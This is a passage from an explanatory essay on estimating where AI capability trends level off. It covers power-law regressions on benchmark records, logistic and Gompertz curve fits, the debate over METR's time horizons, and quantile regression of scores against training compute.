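If *β* is below −1, the power of *T* shrinks to zero as *T* grows, so the total approaches −e^*α*/(*β* + 1) and the record times approach *R*₁ × exp(e^*α*/(*β* + 1)). If *β* is −1 or higher, the total grows without limit and the record times fall towards zero. At exactly −1, the total grows like ln *T*.

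The regression on the first ten records in each category gave average values of *α* = −2.029 and *β* = −1.297. The first improvement is e^(−2.029) = 0.131, or about 13%. The improvements add up to 0.131/0.297 = 0.443, and exp(−0.443) = 0.64, so the average game has a floor at 64% of its first record time. The regression on the first 50 records gave *α* = −2.484 and *β* = −0.934, which implies no positive floor.

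| Number of records | Record time as a share of the first, from the fit to 10 records | The same, from the fit to 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 81% |
| 50 | 74% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 15% |
| No end | 64% | 0% |

After ten records the two fits almost agree, although only one has a floor. Someone with only those ten records would also have had good statistical grounds to believe in the floor, since the 95% range for the average *β* was −1.51 to −1.08, entirely below −1.

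Even if there is a floor, its position is uncertain. With *α* held fixed, the two ends of that range put it at 77% and 20% of the first record time. Adding up the steps one by one instead of integrating lowers the 64% estimate to 59%. Random scatter also makes the average improvement about one and a half times the typical one, and allowing for this brings the floor down to about 46%.

Games also differ from these averages. In the fit to ten records, the estimated spread of *β* implies that about 19% of categories would have slopes above −1 and so no floor. In the fit to 50 records, about 23% would still have a floor. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether the typical speedrun has a positive lower limit. No game can be finished in zero seconds, so a slope of −0.934 must eventually become steeper.

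### The slope for machine learning

For AI, they took results from Papers With Code, a public collection of benchmark scores, up to November 2021. The data contain 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. They turned every score into an error rate *R* and measured improvements on the logit scale:

ln(logit(*R*ₜ) − logit(*R*ₜ₊₁)) = *α* + *β* ln *t* + *ε*

The convergence rule is the same, but the limit is now in logits. A *β* below −1 would mean scores level off below 100%, and a higher *β* means they approach 100%.

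The fit used the 254 benchmarks with at least four records and left out the latest improvement on each. It gave *α* = −1.545 and *β* = −0.573, with a 95% range for *β* from −0.69 to −0.46. This *β* is far above −1, so there is no sign of a ceiling. A record score that starts at 50% and rises in typical steps would reach 70% after ten records, 90% after fifty and 96% after a hundred.

Erdil and Sevilla interpret this as a sign that scores were still far from the best possible. But they don't believe the trend can continue to a perfect score. They suspect that most benchmarks contain some errors that no model can remove, so they expect a "regime shift" to smaller improvements as scores approach that limit. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the standard test images of ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, and found that about 12%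 of the official labels are wrong. This puts ImageNet's ceiling at about 88%. The fitted curve continues past 88%, and a benchmark starting at 50% would reach that level after about 43 records. No benchmark in the data had more than 14 records, so the regression had little chance of detecting a slowdown that late.

The slope is also more of an average than it is for speedruns. Erdil and Sevilla let typical improvement sizes differ between benchmarks but gave all 254 the same *β*, because a separate slope for each did not make the model perform better. If a few dozen benchmarks were already close to their ceilings, they would lower the shared slope a little at most, and this fit could not identify them.

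### How well the regression forecasts

The regression helps to predict the next improvement. Erdil and Sevilla left out one improvement for each benchmark and used the regression to forecast it. They compared this forecast with a forecast of no change and with one from a second regression, in which improvements shrink by a constant factor each time. The L1 error is the average size of the misses, while the L2 error gives large misses extra weight.

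| Forecast | Mean L2 error | Mean L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power-law decay (the main regression) | 16.93% | 10.61% |

The comparison with "no change" makes both regressions look better than they are, since every item in the test was a new record and a forecast of no change was always wrong. A fairer test, on speedruns, was to forecast the record eight weeks ahead, whether or not anyone had beaten it by then. A version of the power-law regression combined with a simple model of timing had an error of 3.17%, against 3.99% for no change.

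The near-tie between the two regressions matters more for estimating ceilings. Under exponential decay, each improvement in logits is a constant fraction of the last, so the improvements have a finite sum and the ceiling is always below 100%. If the first step is 0.21 logits, as in the power-law fit, and each later step is 80% of the one before, the first five steps are 0.21, 0.17, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09, compared with 0.21, 0.14, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.08 under the power law. Scores on a benchmark that starts at 50% would level off at 74% under this exponential decay and approach 100% under the power law.

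The benchmarks in the fit averaged 3.8 improvements each, too few to tell two such series apart even without random scatter. Erdil and Sevilla say that neither their data nor theory is enough to decide between the two forms. Their finding that AI benchmarks show no ceiling therefore depends on the choice of a power law. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, states this assumption before reporting that benchmarks "aren't close to saturation".

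The actual improvements scatter very widely around the fitted line, with a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale. A 95% range covers about four standard deviations, so its upper end is e⁴ ≈ 54 times its lower end. If the typical next step is 0.1 logits, the range runs from about 0.014 to 0.74 logits. For a model at 80%, that means a gain of between a fifth of a percentage point and nine percentage points.

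About one improvement in fifty should be more than seven times the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that sudden large jumps are rare but possible. On Humanity's Last Exam, the step from 8.0% to 21.6% is 1.15 logits, more than five times the typical first step in the fit. That is unusual under the regression but within its 95% range.

### The unknown number of attempts

If developers made attempts at a constant rate and drew their scores from a fixed distribution, each gap between records would be about e times as long as the one before. If the first gap lasted one month, the tenth would last e⁹ months, or about 675 years. In both the speedruns and the AI benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps stay about the same or lengthen slowly. They consider the contradiction too plain to need a statistical test.

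Letting the number of attempts grow over time makes the model fit the dates of the records. But it also removes the information about the endpoint, because a change in the rate of attempts can affect the records in the same way as a change in the tail. The best of *K* draws is usually near the level that one draw in *K* exceeds. An analyst can therefore choose almost any tail and work out how many attempts would have produced a given history of records.

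Suppose the record in a game with no maximum score stands at 50, 60, 70 and 80 points in four successive years. The table gives the total number of attempts needed by each year under three tails. In the first two, the chance that an attempt scores above *x* is ((*L* − *x*)/*L*)⁴, where *L* is the endpoint. The third has no endpoint, and the chance is one in ten at 50 points and falls tenfold with every further ten points.

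| Year | Record | Attempts if the endpoint is 90 | Attempts if the endpoint is 100 | Attempts if there is no endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 81 | 39 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 410 | 123 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 6,561 | 625 | 10,000 |

All three columns fit the records equally well. Only a count of the attempts could distinguish them, and no such count exists for AI. It would have to include abandoned training runs and unpublished variants, and someone would have to decide whether a small change to an old model is a new attempt.

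*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes one way attempts could multiply. It treats each new idea as a recipe made from existing ingredients. Each recipe either includes or omits each ingredient, so *N* ingredients allow 2^*N* recipes. Each recipe's productivity is a draw from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe found so far.

Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, and twenty give about a million. If the distribution of recipe productivity has an exponential tail, the best of *K* recipes grows in proportion to ln *K*, which is 0.69 × *N* for *N* ingredients. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles the productivity of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does productivity, even though very good recipes are extremely rare. The economist Samuel Kortum had earlier needed a much heavier tail to get the same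 result in a model where the number of draws grew only exponentially.

Records could also arrive at a steady pace in this model, because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Half of all recipes are then new, so there is a one-half chance that the best one is among them, however many ingredients there already are. This remains true when productivity has a ceiling, so regular records are not evidence against one. For example, if productivity is spread evenly between 40 and 60, the best recipe from ten ingredients is already at about 59.98, but every further ingredient still has an even chance of setting a record.

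Jones's account predicts that the number of valuable new ideas per year should rise, whereas Kortum's model predicts a constant number. Jones cites rising counts of patents and academic papers as evidence. Erdil and Sevilla still doubt that a growing number of draws is the right way to think about records. They argue that a theory explains very little if it can fit any history by adjusting both the tail and the rate of attempts. Their objection is fair when nobody has measured the rate independently, as is usually the case with AI benchmarks.

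Results that did not set records can also help estimate a ceiling. Berdahl and colleagues looked at the hundred fastest finishers in each year's New York City Marathon. The course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% in the next forty. The record looks almost flat from the mid-1970s, but the top hundred became much faster and more tightly packed until the early 1980s, and then spread out again. A list of records would not show these changes. Leaderboards also keep the scores of models that failed to set a record, so an analyst can at least check whether the whole field is improving or only the best models.

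### What happened to the benchmarks afterwards

Many benchmarks were far from saturation in 2021, but that soon changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that the best systems now match or exceed the human level on ImageNet and on two broad language tests, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix faults in real software, the best result rose from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

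Among the language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 42.9% of those released in the previous two years already had high values on the saturation index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Some of the benchmarks with high values may have stagnated at low scores.

Later events do not refute the regression. Its slope of −0.573 implies that scores approach 100%, and many did come close. Erdil and Sevilla had also said that the trend would have to change near the limit. But "far from saturation" described a distance in logits. Going from 50% to 90% takes about fifty records with typical steps, and far fewer with a few of the large jumps that the regression allows. Their main regression does not include time, so it cannot by itself give a date for either case.

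Scores on some benchmarks had probably already stopped improving at the time. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 record histories from the same Papers With Code collection by shape. They found steady growth in 460 and early gains followed by a long halt in 378. The other 241 stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply, so a flat stretch is not always a ceiling. A halt can mean that a benchmark has reached its ceiling, that methods have stalled, or merely that researchers have lost interest, and the curves alone do not show which.

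The 378 halted histories show a gap in the regression, which uses only the improvements that took place. A benchmark whose record has stood for three years contributes its early, large steps but nothing for those three years, so the regression would largely miss benchmarks at their ceilings. Berdahl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their analysis of waiting times, which leaves out how long each current record has stood. An analysis that counted those unfinished waits would do better, but it would still need a way to distinguish records that nobody can beat from records that nobody is trying to beat.

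## Fitting growth curves that level off

The regression on the sizes of records did not use their dates. Another approach is to plot the same records over time, fit a curve that rises, slows and flattens, and take the height of the flat part as an estimate of the ceiling. However, the data usually lie on the rising part of the curve, which contains very little information about the height of the top.

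### Two curves with an asymptote

The logistic curve from the first section, with asymptote *L*, growth rate *k* and midpoint *t*₀, is

*f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The curve rises fastest at its midpoint, where it stands at *L*/2. This point of fastest rise is the inflection.

The Gompertz curve uses the same three quantities:

*f*(*t*) = *L* × exp(−e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The Gompertz curve's inflection also falls at *t*₀, but the curve is then at only *L*/e, or 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. If a frontier rose fastest as it passed 35%, a logistic curve with that inflection would level off at 70% and a Gompertz curve at 95%.

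### Why early scores leave the ceiling open

Well before the midpoint, the term e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)) is large. With *k* = 1 per year it is 55 four years before the midpoint, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the logistic curve becomes

*f*(*t*) ≈ *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)) = (*L* × e^(−*kt*₀)) × e^(*kt*)

This is exponential growth at rate *k* from a starting level of *L* × e^(−*kt*₀). Early data can determine the rate and the starting level, but not *L* and *t*₀ separately, because the two appear only in that product. If *L* is ten times higher and the midpoint *t*₀ comes ln(10)/*k* years later, the starting level is the same.

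The table compares two logistic curves with *k* = 1 per year. The first has a ceiling of 100 and reaches its midpoint in year 5. The second has a ceiling of 1,000 and reaches its midpoint 2.3 years later. The last column shows the exponential that both curves resemble at first.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
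| 2 | 4.74 | 4.95 | 4.98 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 6 | 73 | 214 | 272 |
| 8 | 95 | 668 | 2,009 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 | 14,841 |

After two years the two curves differ by 4%, although one ends up ten times as high as the other.

A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by exactly the fraction *f*/*L*, the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, for example, it is 5% below the exponential. If each measurement is uncertain by 30%, no single measurement can distinguish the logistic curve from the exponential until the curve is about a third of the way up. Even then, one or two unlucky points can change the estimated ceiling a lot.

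A Gompertz curve has no exponential phase, since its growth rate falls from the start, but this doesn't help much in estimating the ceiling. If the data rise exponentially, the fit can keep improving as the ceiling and the midpoint both increase without limit.

This problem is less severe for percentage scores because *L* cannot exceed 100. Once the record is 80%, the ceiling must lie between 80% and 100%.

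### Five benchmarks with seven to ten points each

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits both curves and a straight line to the frontier on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on broad knowledge), GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The data cover 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. The curve fitting is a preliminary step in a paper about whether AI models have a single general ability.

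| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Asymptote of the chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) equals 2*p* − 2 ln(likelihood), where *p* is the number of fitted parameters and the likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted curve. A lower AIC is better, and only differences in AIC matter. A curve whose AIC is higher than another's by Δ has e^(−Δ/2) times as much support.

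For MMLU, the Gompertz curve has 0.90 times as much support as the logistic curve, and the straight line has 0.58 times as much. If these were the only candidates and all were equally plausible at the start, the probabilities would be about 40% for the logistic curve, 36% for the Gompertz curve and 23% for the straight line. A straight line has no ceiling, so the evidence that MMLU scores level off at all is very weak. The figure of 94% also depends on choosing the logistic curve over the Gompertz curve, which fits almost equally well.

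AIC also favors complicated curves too much when there are few data points. The usual correction adds 2*p*(*p*+1)/(*n* − *p* − 1) for *n* points. Krakauer's logistic curve has four parameters (a lower level, *L*, *k* and *t*₀), and the size of the scatter is a fifth. For the seven MMLU points, the correction adds 60 to the logistic curve's AIC and only 8 to the line's, so the line would then have a much lower AIC. This is because seven points are too few to support a curve with that many parameters, and it is not evidence that MMLU scores will rise in a straight line past 100%.

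The line does much worse on GPQA Diamond, where it has about one six-hundredth of the curve's support before the correction, but even there it has more support than the curve afterward. The test has only 198 questions, so a score of 92% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and it would be hard to tell a ceiling of 92% from one of 95%, even with many more records.

Two other results show that the data only loosely constrain these curves. The asymptote for HumanEval is 104%, which no model can score. Krakauer takes this to mean that HumanEval has not yet levelled off. For MATH, the straight line's AIC is 7.5 points better than the logistic curve's. An unrestricted logistic curve can approximate a straight line arbitrarily closely, so its two extra parameters should make its AIC at most 4 points worse. The fit probably restricted the range of the parameters or failed to find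 their best values, and either problem could affect the other asymptotes too.

Krakauer warns that the sample is small and that most of his conclusions are provisional. He gives no margins of error for the asymptotes.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage score has to level off by 100%, however capable AI becomes. The main dispute about growth curves therefore concerns the time horizon, a measure with no built-in maximum. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

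METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where no usable human time exists. Each AI model then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

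The time horizon is *h*, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

This curve is also logistic, in the logarithm of task length, but it describes a single model. To describe progress across models, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against release date, which means exponential growth in *h* itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

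On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains why it does not fit a logistic curve to the trend. It has seen no slowdown, and when only the left-hand side of the curve is fitted, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The table of two curves above shows the same problem.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which they call a sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The mean squared error was 27.37 for the logistic curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 minutes and 18 minutes.

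They don't give the height of the plateau, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The inflection date, June 6, is about halfway between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, which METR puts at 137 minutes. That suggests a horizon of about two hours at the inflection and a ceiling of about four. An approximate refit to METR's horizons for the same models gives a slightly lower plateau of about 208 minutes, or three and a half hours, with nearly the same error as the published curve.

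The large difference in error depends on how misses are measured. Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in minutes, so the newest models dominate the total. A 10% miss on a 150-minute horizon counts as 15² = 225. METR works with logarithms, where a given percentage error counts the same for every model. In the approximate refit, the sigmoid puts GPT-4's horizon at about 25 seconds, when it is actually around 4 minutes. That error is a factor of nearly ten, but it adds only about 13 to a total squared error of 411 for all 15 models. The exponential's total is about 5,100, which a single 71-minute miss on the newest model would be enough to produce.

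Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair because each side fitted its curve to a different target, and they note that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

The date of the inflection, and therefore whether AI has "passed the inflection point", also depends on the scale. In minutes, a logistic curve speeds up until its midpoint and then slows down. In logarithms of minutes, it has no inflection, because its growth rate, *k*(1 − *f*/*L*), falls from the start. The ceiling is less sensitive to the scale, since a horizon that never exceeds 208 minutes also has a limit in logarithms. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI progress in general. It compares the steep curve of time horizons with the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score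 based on many benchmarks, and concludes that the two graphs are essentially the same picture.

### Later models and the plateau

The plateau did not last. METR had already measured a model above it in December 2025, seven weeks before Ge and colleagues published.

| Model | METR's estimate dates from | Time horizon | Multiple of a 3.5-hour plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 0.5 |
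| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 3.4 |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 h | 7.7 |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate is the cleanest comparison because METR made it with the original set of tasks. It is not decisive, because METR later found a statistical mistake that had inflated its recent time-horizon estimates by up to about a fifth, and its margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction.

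Claude Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence. In a March 2026 research note, METR estimates its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and tests how much this depends on the method. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cuts it to 9 hours, because the curve can then fall more steeply. Strictly better performance can therefore lower the estimate, and a few easy tasks can change it a lot. But both reduced estimates are at least twice the plateau.

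In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and testing software, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already tested. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A time horizon has no maximum, but any set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure, so a levelling-off on METR's graph that spring could have come from the limits of the tasks instead of the models.

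Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Because the tasks differ, the ratio of 7.7 in the table is approximate. Progress was uneven. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

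The doubling time has become shorter, which counts against the sigmoid more directly than any single model's result. If the ceiling were 208 minutes, GPT-5 would already have been at 66% of it, and growth should have slowed to about a third of its early rate. The doubling time should then have lengthened to about nine months and kept lengthening.

This evidence doesn't depend much on the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Some errors could move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the possibility that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the result.

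### Multiplied sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is more interesting than the single curve because it includes a reason for the plateau. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability that comes from training on large amounts of text and the usual refinement afterwards. "Reasoning" is the gain from training a model to work through a problem at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each part is a logistic function of the model's release date. The fitted base curve has its inflection point at November 21, 2024, and the fitted reasoning curve has its inflection point at June 6, 2026.

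The product of several curves that level off can grow for a long time before their ceilings become apparent. Suppose three technologies each improve by a factor of e (about 2.7) every year until they level off one after another. Their product grows about e³ = 20 times a year at first, 7.4 times a year after the first levels off, 2.7 times after the second, and then hardly at all. An observer could mistake much of this growth for a single exponential, even though all three technologies have limits. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of equal, evenly spaced logistic curves. After the last curve's midpoint, the product must lie between a quarter of its ceiling and the full ceiling.

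In this simplified version the growth rate can only fall, but AI's growth rate has risen. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Growth can speed up in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted, because its reasoning term is zero for older models and switches on with o1-preview. So the theorem shows that rapid growth can hide a ceiling, but it doesn't describe the path of METR's data.

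The fit gives only modest support for the ceilings. Replacing both logistic parts with exponentials raised the mean squared error from 204 to 2,875, but METR's simple exponential had an error of only 340 with fewer parameters. The two-part exponential did so badly partly because Ge and colleagues fitted both two-part models to success on individual tasks but measured their errors in minutes.

The plateau follows from the model's assumptions that there are only two parts and that each has a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that judging whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the field. Their forecast and METR's stay close until about July 2026 and then diverge. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November shows no sign of the plateau, though it is still early to judge a curve whose last inflection was in June.

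Ge and colleagues' stated goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They never claimed to have found AI's limit, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the same stated goal. They have a good case that the forecasts are fragile. METR had dismissed a sigmoid partly because its own fit put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues got a reasonable-looking fit to METR's updated data with the inflection in the past, so an inflection date from such a fit is weak evidence for either side.

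### The exponential as a default

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that forecasters tend to expect the flattening around the time they make their forecasts. For example, United Nations projections repeatedly predicted that steady declines in birth rates would level out, and official forecasts repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power. His leading example is the single sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues, because the next model released after their analysis landed far above the curve.

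He argues that the best remedy is to understand the process. The airspeed record flattened at about 3,500 km/h, and an engineer who knew the limits of the engines could have predicted that level. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *x*) chance of lasting another *x* years. The same formula gives a record's chance of surviving when the scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Counting from 2019, the AI trend had lasted seven years, so it had a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two more years and an even chance of lasting another seven.

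The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's trend became steeper in 2024. Counting from then makes the current trend about two years old, which raises the chance of another change within the next two years to one half. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change, so growth could speed up again.

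His list of failed forecasts shows that a slight bend in recent data is a poor reason to expect a plateau. Anyone who predicts a ceiling also needs an argument about what will cause it, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Because he chose the cases for their failure, the list can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

Exponential forecasts have missed too. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about 12 hours by November 2026, less than half the 27 hours that METR found on its new tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 essay by a METR employee, made a guess that looks too high, that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. At METR's current doubling time, 27 hours in late November would grow to only about 35 by then, although the change of tasks makes this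 comparison rough.

### Four trajectories through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from early 2026, tested the shape of the trend more systematically. It uses a statistical model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. A task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes a human, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The reanalysis tried four curves for ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic curve, which accelerates; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve with a ceiling.

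All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed enormously. On a score for predicting data left out of the fit, the four differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities of success were almost equally accurate.

| Trajectory | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
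| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages over many plausible versions of each curve. The 95% range for the 125-year mark is June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. These ranges describe the uncertainty within each shape. The uncertainty about which shape is right is larger, and the author concludes that the choice depends on prior beliefs.

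A METR researcher objected in the comments that the reanalysis used only recent models, and that shapes other than the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the years since 2019 badly. When the author added the older models, the four scores came even closer together, within about three points, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Although the scores were close, the fitted power law bent upwards when it could have bent downwards, so the only support for slowing growth comes from a curve with a built-in ceiling.

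Part of the problem is the scale used to measure task difficulty. The reanalysis assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear in the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the horizon may thus reflect an easy part of the scale, and a later slowdown could mean only that models had reached a harder part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data.

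A fairer way to choose between curves is to hide the later data, fit each curve to the earlier data and see which one best predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted held-out data on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A single logistic curve in the time horizon cannot produce an acceleration in the growth rate, whatever its ceiling. If METR's trend has a logistic ceiling, it belongs to a newer curve that began with the reasoning models and has only about two years of data.

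## Fitting the frontier against training compute

A growth curve plotted against the date mixes several causes of progress, because developers both pay for larger training runs and find better methods. Plotting scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, separates these causes. It also narrows the question to how high present methods can score with a given amount of compute, rather than what all later systems will score.

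A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³ operations.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits such a curve to several thousand models that anyone can download. Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested all its entries the same way and closed in March 2025. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of a base model they share with other entries. Zhang and colleagues count only the compute used to train the base model, so all its versions have the same position on the horizontal axis.

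### A high quantile instead of the best score

Zhang and colleagues estimate the 0.98 quantile of scores at each level of training compute, rather than the best score. This is the level that 98% of models with that much compute score below. They call the resulting curve a capability boundary.

The best score depends on how many models people have made. With normally distributed scores, the expected best of 100 models is about one standard deviation higher than the expected best of 10, while the 0.98 quantile is the same. Judged by best score, a popular base model with hundreds of fine-tuned versions would seem to have a higher ceiling than an equally good but unpopular one.

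A single outlier can also set the maximum. One fine-tuned version of Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on the reasoning puzzles in BBH and 48% on the hard competition problems in MATH Level 5. The next-best versions of the same model scored 36% and 8%. The high-scoring version has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that someone trained it to do well on benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

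A boundary fitted to a quantile is also easier to check against new models. If the 98th-percentile boundary is right, 2% of new models should score above it. A curve through the best scores doesn't predict what share of new models will exceed it.

However, a high quantile reacts slowly to real breakthroughs. If one model in a hundred uses a much better method, the 0.98 quantile hardly moves. Zhang and colleagues argue that other developers soon copy a widely useful improvement, whereas a single unusually high score may come from leaked test questions. Their argument is reasonable for downloadable models, whose makers often publish their methods, but less so for the leading companies, which keep theirs secret.

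### Quantile regression with an S-shaped curve

Ordinary regression penalises misses above and below the curve equally, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. Quantile regression weights them differently. For the 0.98 quantile, the penalty is 0.98 times the distance to the curve for a model above it and 0.02 times the distance for a model below it. Raising the curve by a small amount reduces the total penalty by 0.98 times that amount for each model above and increases it by 0.02 times that amount for each model below. The total penalty is lowest when these changes cancel, which happens when 2% of the models are above the curve.

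The curve itself has the form

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* × σ(*a* + *βz*)

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function. The lower level is *y*₀, and the curve approaches *y*₀ + *L* as compute grows. Zhang and colleagues require *β* to be zero or positive, so more compute never lowers the boundary, and they keep *y*₀ + *L* at or below 100%.

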